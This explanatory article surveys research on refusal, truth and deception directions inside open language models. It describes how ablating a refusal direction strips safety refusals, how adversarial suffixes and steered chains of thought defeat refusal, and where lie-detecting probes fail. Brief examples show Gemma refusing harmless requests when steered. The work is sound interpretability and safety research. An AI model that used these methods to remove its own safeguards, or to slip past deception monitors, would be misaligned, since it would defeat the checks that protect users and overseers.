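# Refusal, truth and deception directions in language models from one billion to a trillion parameters

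## How a direction inside a language model is found, tested and compared across sizes

In a language model, a direction is a vector in the space of the model's internal states along which some property appears to vary. The property may concern the text, such as whether a statement is true, or the model's behaviour, such as whether it refuses a request or lies. Researchers have found such directions in dozens of open models, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. They use these directions to detect behaviour that the output alone does not reveal, and to change behaviour, for example to stop a model from refusing requests. Most of the first experiments used models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, while the largest open models now have about a trillion. To learn whether results about a direction hold in a larger model, researchers need different kinds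 of experiments to find the direction, to show that the model uses it and to measure how well it works.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to the list. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write this, in slightly fuller notation, as

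$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}$$

Here $x^{(l)}$ is the list of numbers for one token at the start of layer $l$. The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP term comes from a small network in the layer, which processes each token separately. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is called an activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, an activation has 4,096 entries, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

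The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that properties correspond to directions in this space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. They argue that a claim that a property corresponds to a direction has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, property and dataset. The wording of the property also matters. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers could tell black discs from white ones only 62 to 75% of the time, but could tell the current player's discs from the opponent's 99% of the time.

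### Finding a direction

The simplest recipe is the difference in means. Take two sets of examples that differ in the property, such as lies and honest answers, record the activation for each example at the same layer and token position, average within each set, and subtract:

$$r = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

The two averages are $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, and $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1.

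Imagine activations with only two entries. If lies average (3, 1) and honest answers average (1, 1), then $r$ = (2, 0) and $\hat r$ = (1, 0), so the whole difference lies in the first entry. A new activation, (2.5, 0.7), has the projection

$$\hat r \cdot x = 1 \times 2.5 + 0 \times 0.7 = 2.5$$

That is nearer to 3 than to 1, and a detector with its threshold halfway, at 2, labels the answer a lie.

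In a real model, researchers must also choose the layer and token position from which to compute a direction. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate at every layer and at each of several token positions just after the user's request. They kept the one that controlled refusal best on separate prompts while changing little else.

A linear probe is any classifier that scores an activation by a weighted sum of its entries, and the projection above is already one. A common trained version is logistic regression:

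$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ so that $p$ is near 1 on lies and near 0 on honest answers. With $w$ = (2, 0) and $b$ = −4, the activation (2.5, 0.7) gives a probability of $p = \sigma(1) \approx 0.73$.

The weights also form a direction, though often a different one from the difference in means. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why. If a second property varies within each class and its direction overlaps with that of the first, logistic regression tilts away from the overlap to reduce the interference. Suppose that in the toy example each entry has variance 1 within each class and the two entries have covariance 0.5, so they tend to rise together. For bell-shaped classes like these, the direction that separates best is $\Sigma^{-1} r$, where $\Sigma$ is the matrix of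 those variances and covariances. Here that direction is a multiple of (2, −1). The class means lie 2.3 standard deviations apart along (2, −1), compared with 2 along (1, 0), so the tilted direction is the better detector even though the class means do not differ in the second entry.

Cosine similarity measures how far two directions agree:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

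The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Between (1, 0) and (2, −1) it is 0.89. In spaces of many dimensions, two random vectors are almost always nearly at right angles. With 4,096 entries, their cosine typically has an absolute value of about 0.016. A cosine of 0.5 between two directions in such a model is therefore far above chance, though the directions are still far from identical.

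Having many dimensions can also make a probe look better than it is. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate 256 points under practically any labelling, even a random one. A perfect score on the training examples is therefore no evidence that the probe has found a real pattern, so researchers have to test it on fresh examples.

### Adding and removing a direction

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

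$$x' = x + \alpha \hat r$$

With $\alpha = 2$, the activation (2.5, 0.7) becomes (4.5, 0.7). The same step moves the average honest activation, (1, 1), to the average lying activation, (3, 1). *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses this gap between the class averages as its unit of steering strength.

The tilted direction works well for detection but less well for steering. Adding (2, −1) to (1, 1) gives (3, 0), whose second entry doesn't match the average lie's. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found this split in three real models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property, steering favoured directions closer to the difference in means than probing did. The properties were truthfulness and sentiment, and the pattern may not hold for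 all others. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bajwa and Poesio found the same pattern for deception but the reverse for sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with a user's false belief.

Ablation removes the component along the direction:

$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

The activation (2.5, 0.7) becomes (0, 0.7). Every other activation also has 0 in its first entry, so lies and honest answers no longer differ along $\hat r$. Arditi and colleagues add a direction at only one layer but ablate it at every layer and token, because a later layer could otherwise add the component back.

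However, zero is not a neutral value. In the example, the two classes average 3 and 1 in the first entry, so setting it to zero moves both past the honest average of 1. Part of ablation's effect can therefore come from steering.

### Readable, used, and the only one

Papers about directions make three claims that are easy to confuse: a probe can read a property from a direction, the model uses that direction, and no other direction serves the same function.

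A probe's score on fresh examples measures only how well a property can be read from the model's activations. Even then the score can mislead, because the probe may be detecting something else that accompanies the property in its training data. Marks and Tegmark raise this worry about earlier truth probes, some of which failed on sentences containing the word "not". The usual check is transfer, which is the probe's performance on datasets or kinds of behaviour absent from its training.

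Intervening on a direction tests whether the model uses it. If ablating the direction stops a behaviour, the behaviour depended on it. The direction is enough to cause the behaviour if steering along it produces the behaviour where it would not otherwise occur. A direction can be readable from the activations and still fail these tests. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports an experiment in which a linear map recovered the truth perfectly from a model's activations, yet small pushes along the fitted direction did not change how often the model answered truthfully. This test was limited, because the model gave no truthful answers in that setting to begin with, so only an increase could have shown up.

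Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truth probe for Google's Gemma 2 9B after instructing the model to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned components. Removing 16 components that mattered both to the probe and to the model's answer flipped that answer on 13% of statements. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%. Removing 16 random ones flipped 1%, which provides a baseline because any intervention does some damage. Among 800 statements, 86 answers went from "true" to "false" and 4 went the other way, with no gain in accuracy. The removal therefore worked as a push towards "false", much as the arithmetic of the toy example would suggest.

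Researchers test whether a direction is the only one that encodes a concept by removing it and checking whether the concept can still be predicted from what remains. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues did this in *Null It Out* (2020) for gender in word vectors, the lists of numbers that older language systems assigned to single words. They trained a linear classifier to predict gender, projected out its direction, trained a new classifier on the remainder, and repeated. The first classifier was 100% accurate. After 35 rounds, linear accuracy had fallen to 49.3%, about chance, but a small non-linear network still reached 85.0%. Gender was therefore readable from many directions, and partly from structure that no single direction captures.

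Researchers can also compare directions by ablating one and measuring how the model behaves. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed refusal directions for eleven categories of request and found typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 between them. After they ablated the direction for unsafe requests, models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond the models' abilities.

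Even if removing the direction had eliminated every refusal, that would not have proved the direction unique, because removing another one might have worked too. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used numerical optimisation to search for alternatives and found cones of directions that each control refusal. They also caution that two directions at right angles need not be independent, because intervening on one can change how later layers use the other.

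### Scores and thresholds

A probe gives each answer a score and flags the answer as a lie if the score is above a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Balanced accuracy uses a fixed threshold and averages the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. The true positive rate at 1% false positives is the share of lies flagged when the threshold is set to flag only 1% of honest answers.

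Suppose four honest answers score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four lies score 3.5, 5, 6 and 7. The lie scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs of one lie and one honest answer, so AUROC is 0.94. A threshold of 4.5 catches three of the four lies and passes every honest answer, for a balanced accuracy of (0.75 + 1)/2, or 0.875. If the developer instead set the threshold at 6.5, because harmless answers in everyday chat score that high, the detector would catch only one of the four lies and balanced accuracy would drop to 0.625. At a threshold of 8, balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing, although AUROC would still be 0.94.

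Real detectors show the same gap. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) set their thresholds on replies to Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions. On models they had trained to lie, one probe had an AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of 0.52. A threshold set on different data can also be too low. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. They set a linear probe for Llama 2 7B to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated set, but it flagged 19.8% of harmless prompts from real users.

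Detecting rare behaviour requires a limit on false positives as strict as 1%. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, a detector that catches 90% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers raises about eleven false alarms for every lie it catches, even though its balanced accuracy is 0.945. Strict thresholds are also unreliable when they are set using few examples. With 200 honest examples, a 1% threshold depends on the two highest scores.

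### What "larger" can mean

A direction from one model has no meaning in another without a translation, because the two models' activation vectors can differ in length and their entries play different roles. Sadeghi and Becker fitted such translations, and the translated probes kept 81 to 91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC. Researchers studying model size more often repeat the whole procedure in each model, then compare probe scores and the effects of ablation and steering. Equal steering strengths are hard to define, however, because activation scales differ so much between models.

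Researchers comparing models of different sizes also need a rule for choosing the layer. Sadeghi and Becker fixed the layer in advance at about 44% of each model's depth. Searching for the best layer in each model gives deeper models more chances to score well by luck.

"Larger" can mean more total parameters, more active parameters or a higher capability score. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Its total parameters determine how much it can store, while its active parameters, the ones used for a given token, determine roughly how much computation that token gets. The table gives both counts and a capability score for four of the models that Cooney and colleagues tested. Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The scores come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index,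 which combines results from many benchmarks and measures neither storage nor computation.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 | 10 | 42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 | 70 | 14 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 | 3 | 44 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 | 27 | 46 |

Among the three Qwen models, the score falls as total parameters rise. Llama 3.3 70B has the most active parameters but the lowest score, and even a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model scores 27, nearly twice Llama's score. A probe that works better on larger models by one measure of size may work worse on larger models by another. None of the three columns gives the width of the residual stream, the space that the directions occupy. Mixture-of-experts models have most of their parameters in the experts, so their total can grow a great deal while that width stays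 the same.

Many studies therefore use a model series, which is several sizes from one family. This removes some of the differences between models, but each member is still a separate training run with its own starting point and sometimes its own data and fine-tuning. The four Qwen chat models that Arditi and colleagues used, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, provide only four observations, so one unusual run can create or hide a trend. Pooling families gives more observations but also adds more differences. In the same study, the Qwen models had learned to refuse through fine-tuning on examples, and the Gemma models through preference optimisation, which trains a model on judgements of which answer is better. A contrast between Gemma 2B and Qwen 72B could therefore come from the 70 billion extra parameters or from how each company trained its model to refuse.

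## The refusal direction in thirteen chat models of up to 72 billion parameters

The claim that a single direction controls refusal comes from Arditi and colleagues, who published it in June 2024 after testing thirteen open chat models. Their April 2024 preview, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, describes how they first tried to trace the circuit behind refusal, meaning the particular neurons and attention heads that produce it, but found only a rough outline. They then looked at the activations as a whole and asked whether many different harmful requests all raise one common signal. If they do, removing the signal should stop refusals and adding it should cause them.

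Parts of this were already known. In 2023 Zou and colleagues had shown that adding a "harmfulness" direction to Vicuna 13B raised its refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. Rimsky and colleagues had steered a model's answers to multiple-choice questions about refusing, but the same steering did little to stop refusals in free text. Arditi and colleagues stopped refusals in free text and repeated the experiment across five model families.

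### Models and instructions

| Family | Developer | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Largest relative to smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba | 1.8, 7, 14, 72 | 40 times |
| Yi | 01.AI | 6, 34 | 6 times |
| Gemma | Google | 2, 7 | 3.5 times |
| Llama 2 | Meta | 7, 13, 70 | 10 times |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 8, 70 | 9 times |

Only Qwen and Llama 2 have more than two sizes, so we can look for anything like a trend only in these two families. The other three families each have one smaller model and one larger one.

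For each model, the team computed difference-in-means directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The harmful ones came from public datasets for testing safety training, such as AdvBench, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca. The team used another 32 of each kind to choose among the candidate directions, then tested the chosen direction on instructions from neither set.

The two sets differ both in what the user asks for and in how the model responds, because a chat model with safety training refuses most of the first set and answers most of the second. A direction computed from this contrast could therefore reflect the harmfulness of the request, the decision to refuse it, or both.

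### Choosing one vector from hundreds

A chat model receives each instruction inside a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the user's text to mark where the reply begins. At these tokens, the model has processed the whole request but has not started to answer. The team took one candidate direction from each of these tokens at each layer. Qwen 1.8B has five such tokens and 24 layers, which gives 120 candidates. Qwen 72B has the same five tokens and 80 layers, which gives 400.

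Generating and grading full answers for every candidate would have been slow, so they used a shortcut. Refusals tend to start with the same few tokens, such as "I" in "I cannot help". If $P$ is the total probability that the model gives to these tokens as the first of its reply, the refusal score is the log-odds:

$$s = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

A $P$ of 0.9 gives a score of 2.2, a $P$ of 0.5 gives 0, and a $P$ of 0.1 gives −2.2.

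Among the candidates that met three conditions, the winning candidate had the lowest average score on the 32 harmful validation instructions when ablated. First, adding the candidate had to bring the average score on harmless instructions above zero. Second, ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless instructions almost unchanged, with an average KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) below 0.1. A shift from 90:10 to 70:30 between two possible next words would exceed that limit. Third, the candidate could not come from the last fifth of the layers, where activations are close to the output and a direction may do little more than raise or lower the probability of particular words.

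Because of these conditions, the selected direction was bound to do reasonably well at stopping refusals, causing them and preserving other behaviour, at least on the validation prompts. Its success on new prompts is still informative, since all the candidates could have failed the conditions, or the effects might not have carried over. The addition result in the team's preview is cleaner evidence in one respect, because the team had selected those directions only for stopping refusals and found that adding them also caused refusals.

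### Refusal with the direction ablated

The main test used the 100 harmful instructions of JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories, including fraud, malware, harassment and privacy. The team generated answers with and without ablation and checked each for stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry". They also used Llama Guard 2, Meta's content classifier, to label each answer safe or unsafe. This second score matters because an answer can contain no stock phrases and still be harmless.

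Ablating the refusal direction sharply reduced refusals in all thirteen models, including the largest in each family. In Llama 3 8B, the share of refused instructions fell from 95% to 1%. However, this test is poor at showing whether the effect varies with model size, because there is little room for models to differ when refusals are close to zero. With 100 instructions, a difference between one refusal and four could easily be chance.

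A second benchmark, HarmBench, counts an attempt as successful only if a classifier judges that the answer carries out the harmful request. Without any intervention, the success rate on direct requests was under 1% for the Llama 2 models and under 10% for the Qwen models. The table gives the success rates that Arditi and colleagues measured on 159 requests with the refusal direction removed. They ran each model with its default system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation, and without one.

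| Model | Default system prompt | No system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |

In Qwen the effect stays level, with the 7B and 72B models differing by two requests out of 159 with the default system prompt and by seven without it. In Llama 2 the effect weakens. Without a system prompt, the success rate drops by 17 points from the 7B to the 70B model, more than sampling error would readily explain. The entire drop occurs between the 7B and 13B models, and the 70B model scores slightly higher than the 13B one. With the default prompt, the success rate falls from 36 requests out of 159 in the 7B model to 7 in the 70B model.

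The wording of the system prompts probably explains much of the difference between the families. Qwen's default prompt does little more than describe the model as a helpful assistant, while Llama 2's includes lengthy instructions to avoid harmful and unethical content. A model can still follow instructions without its refusal direction, so Llama 2 may keep refusing because of its prompt. The ablation would leave this second route to refusal mostly intact, and the route would work better in the larger models, perhaps because they follow instructions more closely. The results would look the same if the selection procedure had found a less complete direction in the 13B and 70B models, and three models are too few to distinguish these explanations.

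### Refusal with the direction added

For the opposite test, the team added the unscaled difference in means, $r$, while the models answered harmless instructions from Alpaca. They added it at every token, in the layer it came from. This moves the average harmless activation onto the average harmful one, so the size of the shift depends on each model's own activations. That partly avoids the problem of comparing steering strengths between models whose activations differ in scale.

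All thirteen models began refusing requests that they would normally answer. Gemma 7B, asked for five books about machine learning, replied that listing them would be unethical and potentially harmful. Asked why gamification matters in education, it answered that gamification is addictive and has no place in teaching. As with ablation, the effect appeared in the smallest and the largest model of every family. The larger models may still have been more or less sensitive to the direction than the smaller ones. Comparing them would require the minimum strength that causes refusals in each model, and the experiment tested only one strength, which was large enough to cause refusals in all of them.

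### What else changed

To look for side effects, Arditi and colleagues tested the models on standard benchmarks with and without the direction. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, ARC tests school science, and GSM8K contains math word problems. TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The table shows the percentage-point change in score for the largest model in each family.

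| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Most changes on the first three benchmarks are under one point, and they include both gains and losses. GSM8K has about 1,300 questions, so even Llama 2's gain of 1.5 points is within the noise. Yi's loss of 1.4 points on MMLU is less likely to be noise because that benchmark has about 14,000 questions.

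On TruthfulQA, by contrast, all five scores fell. Each drop is smaller than the margin of error for a single score on 817 questions, which is roughly three points either way. But if rises and falls were equally likely, all five scores would fall only one time in 32. The drops show no clear relation to model size. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models lost 1.0 and 2.3 points, and Gemma 7B lost 2.4.

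The team's explanation is that TruthfulQA includes categories close to what models refuse to discuss, such as conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation. A model that refuses less may also accept false premises more readily. Another possibility is that the refusal direction overlaps with whatever the model uses to distinguish true statements from false ones. The benchmark scores are consistent with both explanations.

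The selection rule also partly explains the small losses on the other benchmarks, because it discarded any candidate direction whose ablation noticeably disturbed harmless answers. The benchmarks therefore show that each model has a direction with few such side effects, but they are weaker evidence about refusal directions in general. Exam questions also don't measure some changes, such as in how a model handles a long conversation or a user in distress.

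### One direction, or the only one

The two interventions support the causal claim that, in these models and on these prompts, refusal depended on the component that ablation removed, and that adding the direction was enough to produce refusal. The paper's title goes a little further, since "a single direction" suggests that there is only one.

The method could not have found more than one refusal direction, because subtracting one average from another always yields a single vector, however many directions the model uses for refusal. As a further argument for a single direction, the team's preview reported that activations for harmful and harmless instructions separated along the direction of greatest variance alone. But that separation only shows how the model represents the two kinds of request. Activations along other directions could still influence refusal, even if they differ little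 between the two.

Simple geometry also allows several vectors to pass both tests. Take a unit vector $v$ whose cosine similarity with the refusal direction $\hat r$ is $c$. Adding $\alpha v$ pushes the activation by $\alpha c$ along $\hat r$, so with $c = 0.5$ a dose twice as large has the same effect along $\hat r$. Ablating $v$ from an activation $a\hat r$ leaves

$$\hat r \cdot (a \hat r - a c\, v) = a(1 - c^2)$$

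With $c = 0.5$, three quarters of the signal remains. If the model refuses only when the signal exceeds, say, 80% of its usual strength, ablating $v$ also stops refusals. Both vectors would then look necessary and sufficient, though here $v$ works only through its overlap with $\hat r$. In a different case, a direction in an early layer causes another in a later layer, which causes the refusal. An experimenter could then block or trigger refusal at either point.

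Later work found more than one refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found whole cones of them, and Joad and colleagues found that the directions for safety refusals resemble one another more than they resemble the directions for refusing requests beyond a model's abilities.

### Refusal or harm

Arditi and colleagues call their vector the refusal direction for convenience. They make no claim about what it represents, and say in the preview that it could stand for "harm", "danger" or something with no human name. Gemma's replies are weak evidence that it represents harm. The model called machine-learning books a danger when it declined, but a model that has started to refuse for any reason is likely to give the kind of justification that refusals in its training data contained.

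In an experiment on Qwen 1.8B, however, the refusal direction tracked whether the model was about to refuse more closely than whether the request was harmful. Researchers took harmful instructions that the model refused and appended an adversarial suffix, a string of text that an automated search had found to make the model comply. Although the requests were just as harmful, the activations' alignment with the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless instructions, while random text of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix.

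Zou and colleagues' harmfulness directions in Vicuna 13B, by contrast, still classified requests correctly when similar suffixes had made the model comply. Since the models and methods differ, the two results alone don't prove that harm and refusal have separate directions. Zhao and colleagues tested this more directly in 2025. According to *Minionese* (2026), a paper on the safety of multilingual models, they extracted a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the tokens after it, and showed by intervention that the two work separately. A model can therefore still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak stops it from refusing. Arditi and colleagues took all their candidate directions from the tokens after the instruction, which is consistent with their having found the refusal direction.

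### Limits the researchers state

Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof. They expect that better ways of extracting the direction exist, and acknowledge that their own relies on heuristics. One of these is the list of opening tokens, which experimenters have to write for each model family and which fails if a model refuses in an unusual way. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for this list by choosing the direction and layer from cosine similarities between activations, without looking at the model's output. It steered models about as well as earlier methods, and could also find refusal directions in models with weak safety training.

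The suffix experiment uses only one suffix and one model, the smallest of the thirteen. The researchers also do not explain how a model computes the direction from the text of a request, or how later layers turn it into the words of a refusal.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" states that its finding may not hold for larger models, including proprietary frontier models, or for models fine-tuned by other methods. The largest open models now have about fourteen times as many parameters as Qwen 72B. They also differ in design and training. All thirteen models in the study used every parameter for every token, and none had been trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering.

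## Refusal in newer models, including reasoning and mixture-of-experts designs

Many open models released since 2024 write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Many also have a mixture-of-experts design, so each token passes through only part of the model. Either change could let a model refuse in a way that no single direction captures. But ordinary chat models already had more than one refusal direction, so if a single direction fails to capture refusal in a newer model, the new design may not be the cause.

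### Many directions with one effect

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions by numerical optimisation instead of subtracting averages. They adjusted a random vector so that adding it would cause refusals and ablating it would stop them without changing answers to harmless requests. They then extended the search to several vectors at right angles to one another, and required every mixture of them to work as well:

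$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

These mixtures form a cone. The weights cannot be negative, because subtracting one refusal direction would work against the others.

To test a cone, the team drew 256 directions from it and ablated them one at a time. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions rose, with a marked drop beyond four in Gemma 2 2B.

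A five-dimensional cone could come from a single mechanism, because a vector can control refusal merely by overlapping with one underlying direction. Five mutually perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ with that direction, and each would cause refusals at a large enough strength. Ablation is a harder test to pass, because removing any one of the five leaves 80% of the signal.

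Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions that meet a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are independent in this sense if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. Directions at right angles to each other often failed this test. The team still found several independent directions that each stopped some refusals, although each additional one had less effect. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four of them together stopped more refusals than ablating the difference-in-means direction. These directions are better evidence for several mechanisms than the cones are. However, the team optimised every direction towards sample answers it had generated with the difference-in-means direction, so the search may have favoured directions with similar effects.

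The optimised directions also had smaller side effects. Ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered Qwen 2.5 14B's score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, from 70.8 to 63.3, while ablating the optimised direction lowered it only to 67.9. Across seven models, the drop was 40% smaller on average with the optimised directions. Part of the drop that Arditi and colleagues saw on this benchmark may therefore come from how they estimated the direction rather than from the loss of refusal.

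Joad and colleagues kept the difference in means but computed it separately for eleven categories of request, including requests for help with crimes, questions that assume the model has a body, and questions too incomplete to answer. They steered Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B along each direction and tested them on 200 prompts, chosen so that each unsteered model refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones.

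In 31 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, the steered model refused at least 88% of the harmful prompts and at least 85% of the harmless ones. Both exceptions involved the direction for incomplete requests, which hardly changed Qwen's refusal rate. Steering made the models refuse more often but did not make them better at distinguishing which requests they should refuse. The wording of the replies depended on the direction. The direction for questions about having a body produced replies that emphasised the model's non-human nature, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

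When nearly every prompt leads to a refusal, the directions' refusal rates can't differ much. At lower strengths, refusals rose slightly more gradually along the directions for requests that were not safety problems.

Ablation separated the directions much more clearly. On a mixed set of harmful requests, no single-category direction removed more than 14% of refusals in Gemma or 39% in Llama. In Qwen, single-category directions removed between 1% and 74%. A direction computed from all eleven categories together removed 81% in Gemma, about 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen. The exact percentages call for some caution, because Joad and colleagues also report that ablating the safety direction nearly ended safety refusals, which is hard to reconcile with its small effect on the mixed set.

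A simple model explains how the directions can differ and still act as one control. Suppose that each direction has a part $s$ that all eleven share and a part $u_i$ of its own, with all these parts at right angles and of length 1:

$$d_i = \frac{s + u_i}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the range Joad and colleagues measured. Adding any of them moves the activation along $s$ by 0.71 times the steering strength, so all of them cause refusals, though their separate parts can still affect the wording of the refusal. Removing one direction leaves half of the signal along $s$, which may be enough for the model to keep refusing. Averaging all eleven shrinks the separate parts, so the average has a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{11/12} \approx 0.96$ with $s$, and removing it leaves a twelfth of the signal.

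The cosine similarities alone would not establish that the categories share a refusal signal, because the team computed ten of the eleven directions by subtracting the average of the same pool of harmless prompts. If the harmless average and the averages for two categories were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions would have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5. The steering and ablation results are stronger evidence. A sparse autoencoder added some support, because a small group of its learned components was active in refusals of every kind, while others were active in only one or a few categories.

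The same explanation fits the cones, since refusal is close to a yes-or-no outcome and many different internal changes can push a model toward the same outcome. Joad and colleagues tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and made no claim about models of 70 billion or more.

### Refusal in the chain of thought

In a reasoning model, the chain of thought becomes part of the input to the final answer. If the chain of thought contains reasons to refuse, it can restore the refusal signal after an intervention has weakened that signal. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Single Direction*, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning text from its much larger R1 model.

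Yang and colleagues used 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused. They steered the model away from refusal along a difference-in-means direction and varied how the chain of thought was handled.

| Steering during the answer | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Original text | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | New text, written under steering | 94% |
| No | New text, written under steering | 48% |

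The original reasoning counteracted the steering, since removing that reasoning raised the share of answered requests from 39% to 70%. Reasoning written under steering had the opposite effect, and by itself led the model to answer about half of the requests even after the team switched the steering off. The steered figures come from the most effective layer in each condition, so they make the method look somewhat better than it is.

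Steering along a single direction was therefore still enough to control refusal in this model if it was active while the model wrote its reasoning, but it was much less effective once the reasoning had been written. Model size cannot explain why the written reasoning now affects refusal, because this model has the same number of parameters as the Llama model it came from. The experiment does not show which parts of the reasoning mattered. Yang and colleagues noticed that the original chains of thought dwelt on ethics and the steered ones left it out, but they did not check this across all the samples or test whether removing the ethical passages would change the answers.

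### The exception in GPT-OSS-20B

GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, combines a chain of thought with a mixture-of-experts design. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, estimated its refusal direction in three ways and tested each estimate on new requests from a range of categories. Ablating the direction from the end of the prompt turned 4% of refusals into coherent answers, and ablating the one from the last token of the chain of thought turned none. Ablating the average direction over the whole chain of thought removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the text incoherent. A test based only on the absence of refusal phrases could have counted that incoherent text as a success.

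Reblitz-Richardson also ablated a single direction in three models that do not write a chain of thought.

| Model | Requests refused before ablation | Requests refused after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 57.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 47.5% |

OLMo is a family of models from the American research institute Ai2. OLMo and Qwen behaved much like the models of 2024, but Llama 3.1 still refused about half of the requests it had refused before. This is surprising because the same kind of intervention had ended almost all refusals in Llama 3 8B. It may be because Reblitz-Richardson edited a single layer of each model, whereas Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer. Later layers in Llama 3.1 could then have restored the signal.

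Llama's refusal direction also overlapped with something other than refusal. Ablating it lowered the model's accuracy on 48 moral judgement questions from 75% to 60%, whereas ablating random directions left accuracy near 75%. The changes in OLMo and Qwen were small enough to be noise.

Even OLMo's clean result depended on the ablation method. The ablation in the table changed one layer's weights so that they no longer wrote the direction. When Reblitz-Richardson instead removed the direction from the activations at one layer, refusals among 100 harmful requests rose from 62 to 78. The model refused 33 requests it had previously answered and answered 17 it had previously refused. Removing five random directions did not change whether it refused any of the requests. Zero may have lain between the refusal component's typical values for refused and answered requests, so that removing the component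 moved both groups towards the middle. A failed ablation does not by itself prove that a model lacks a refusal direction.

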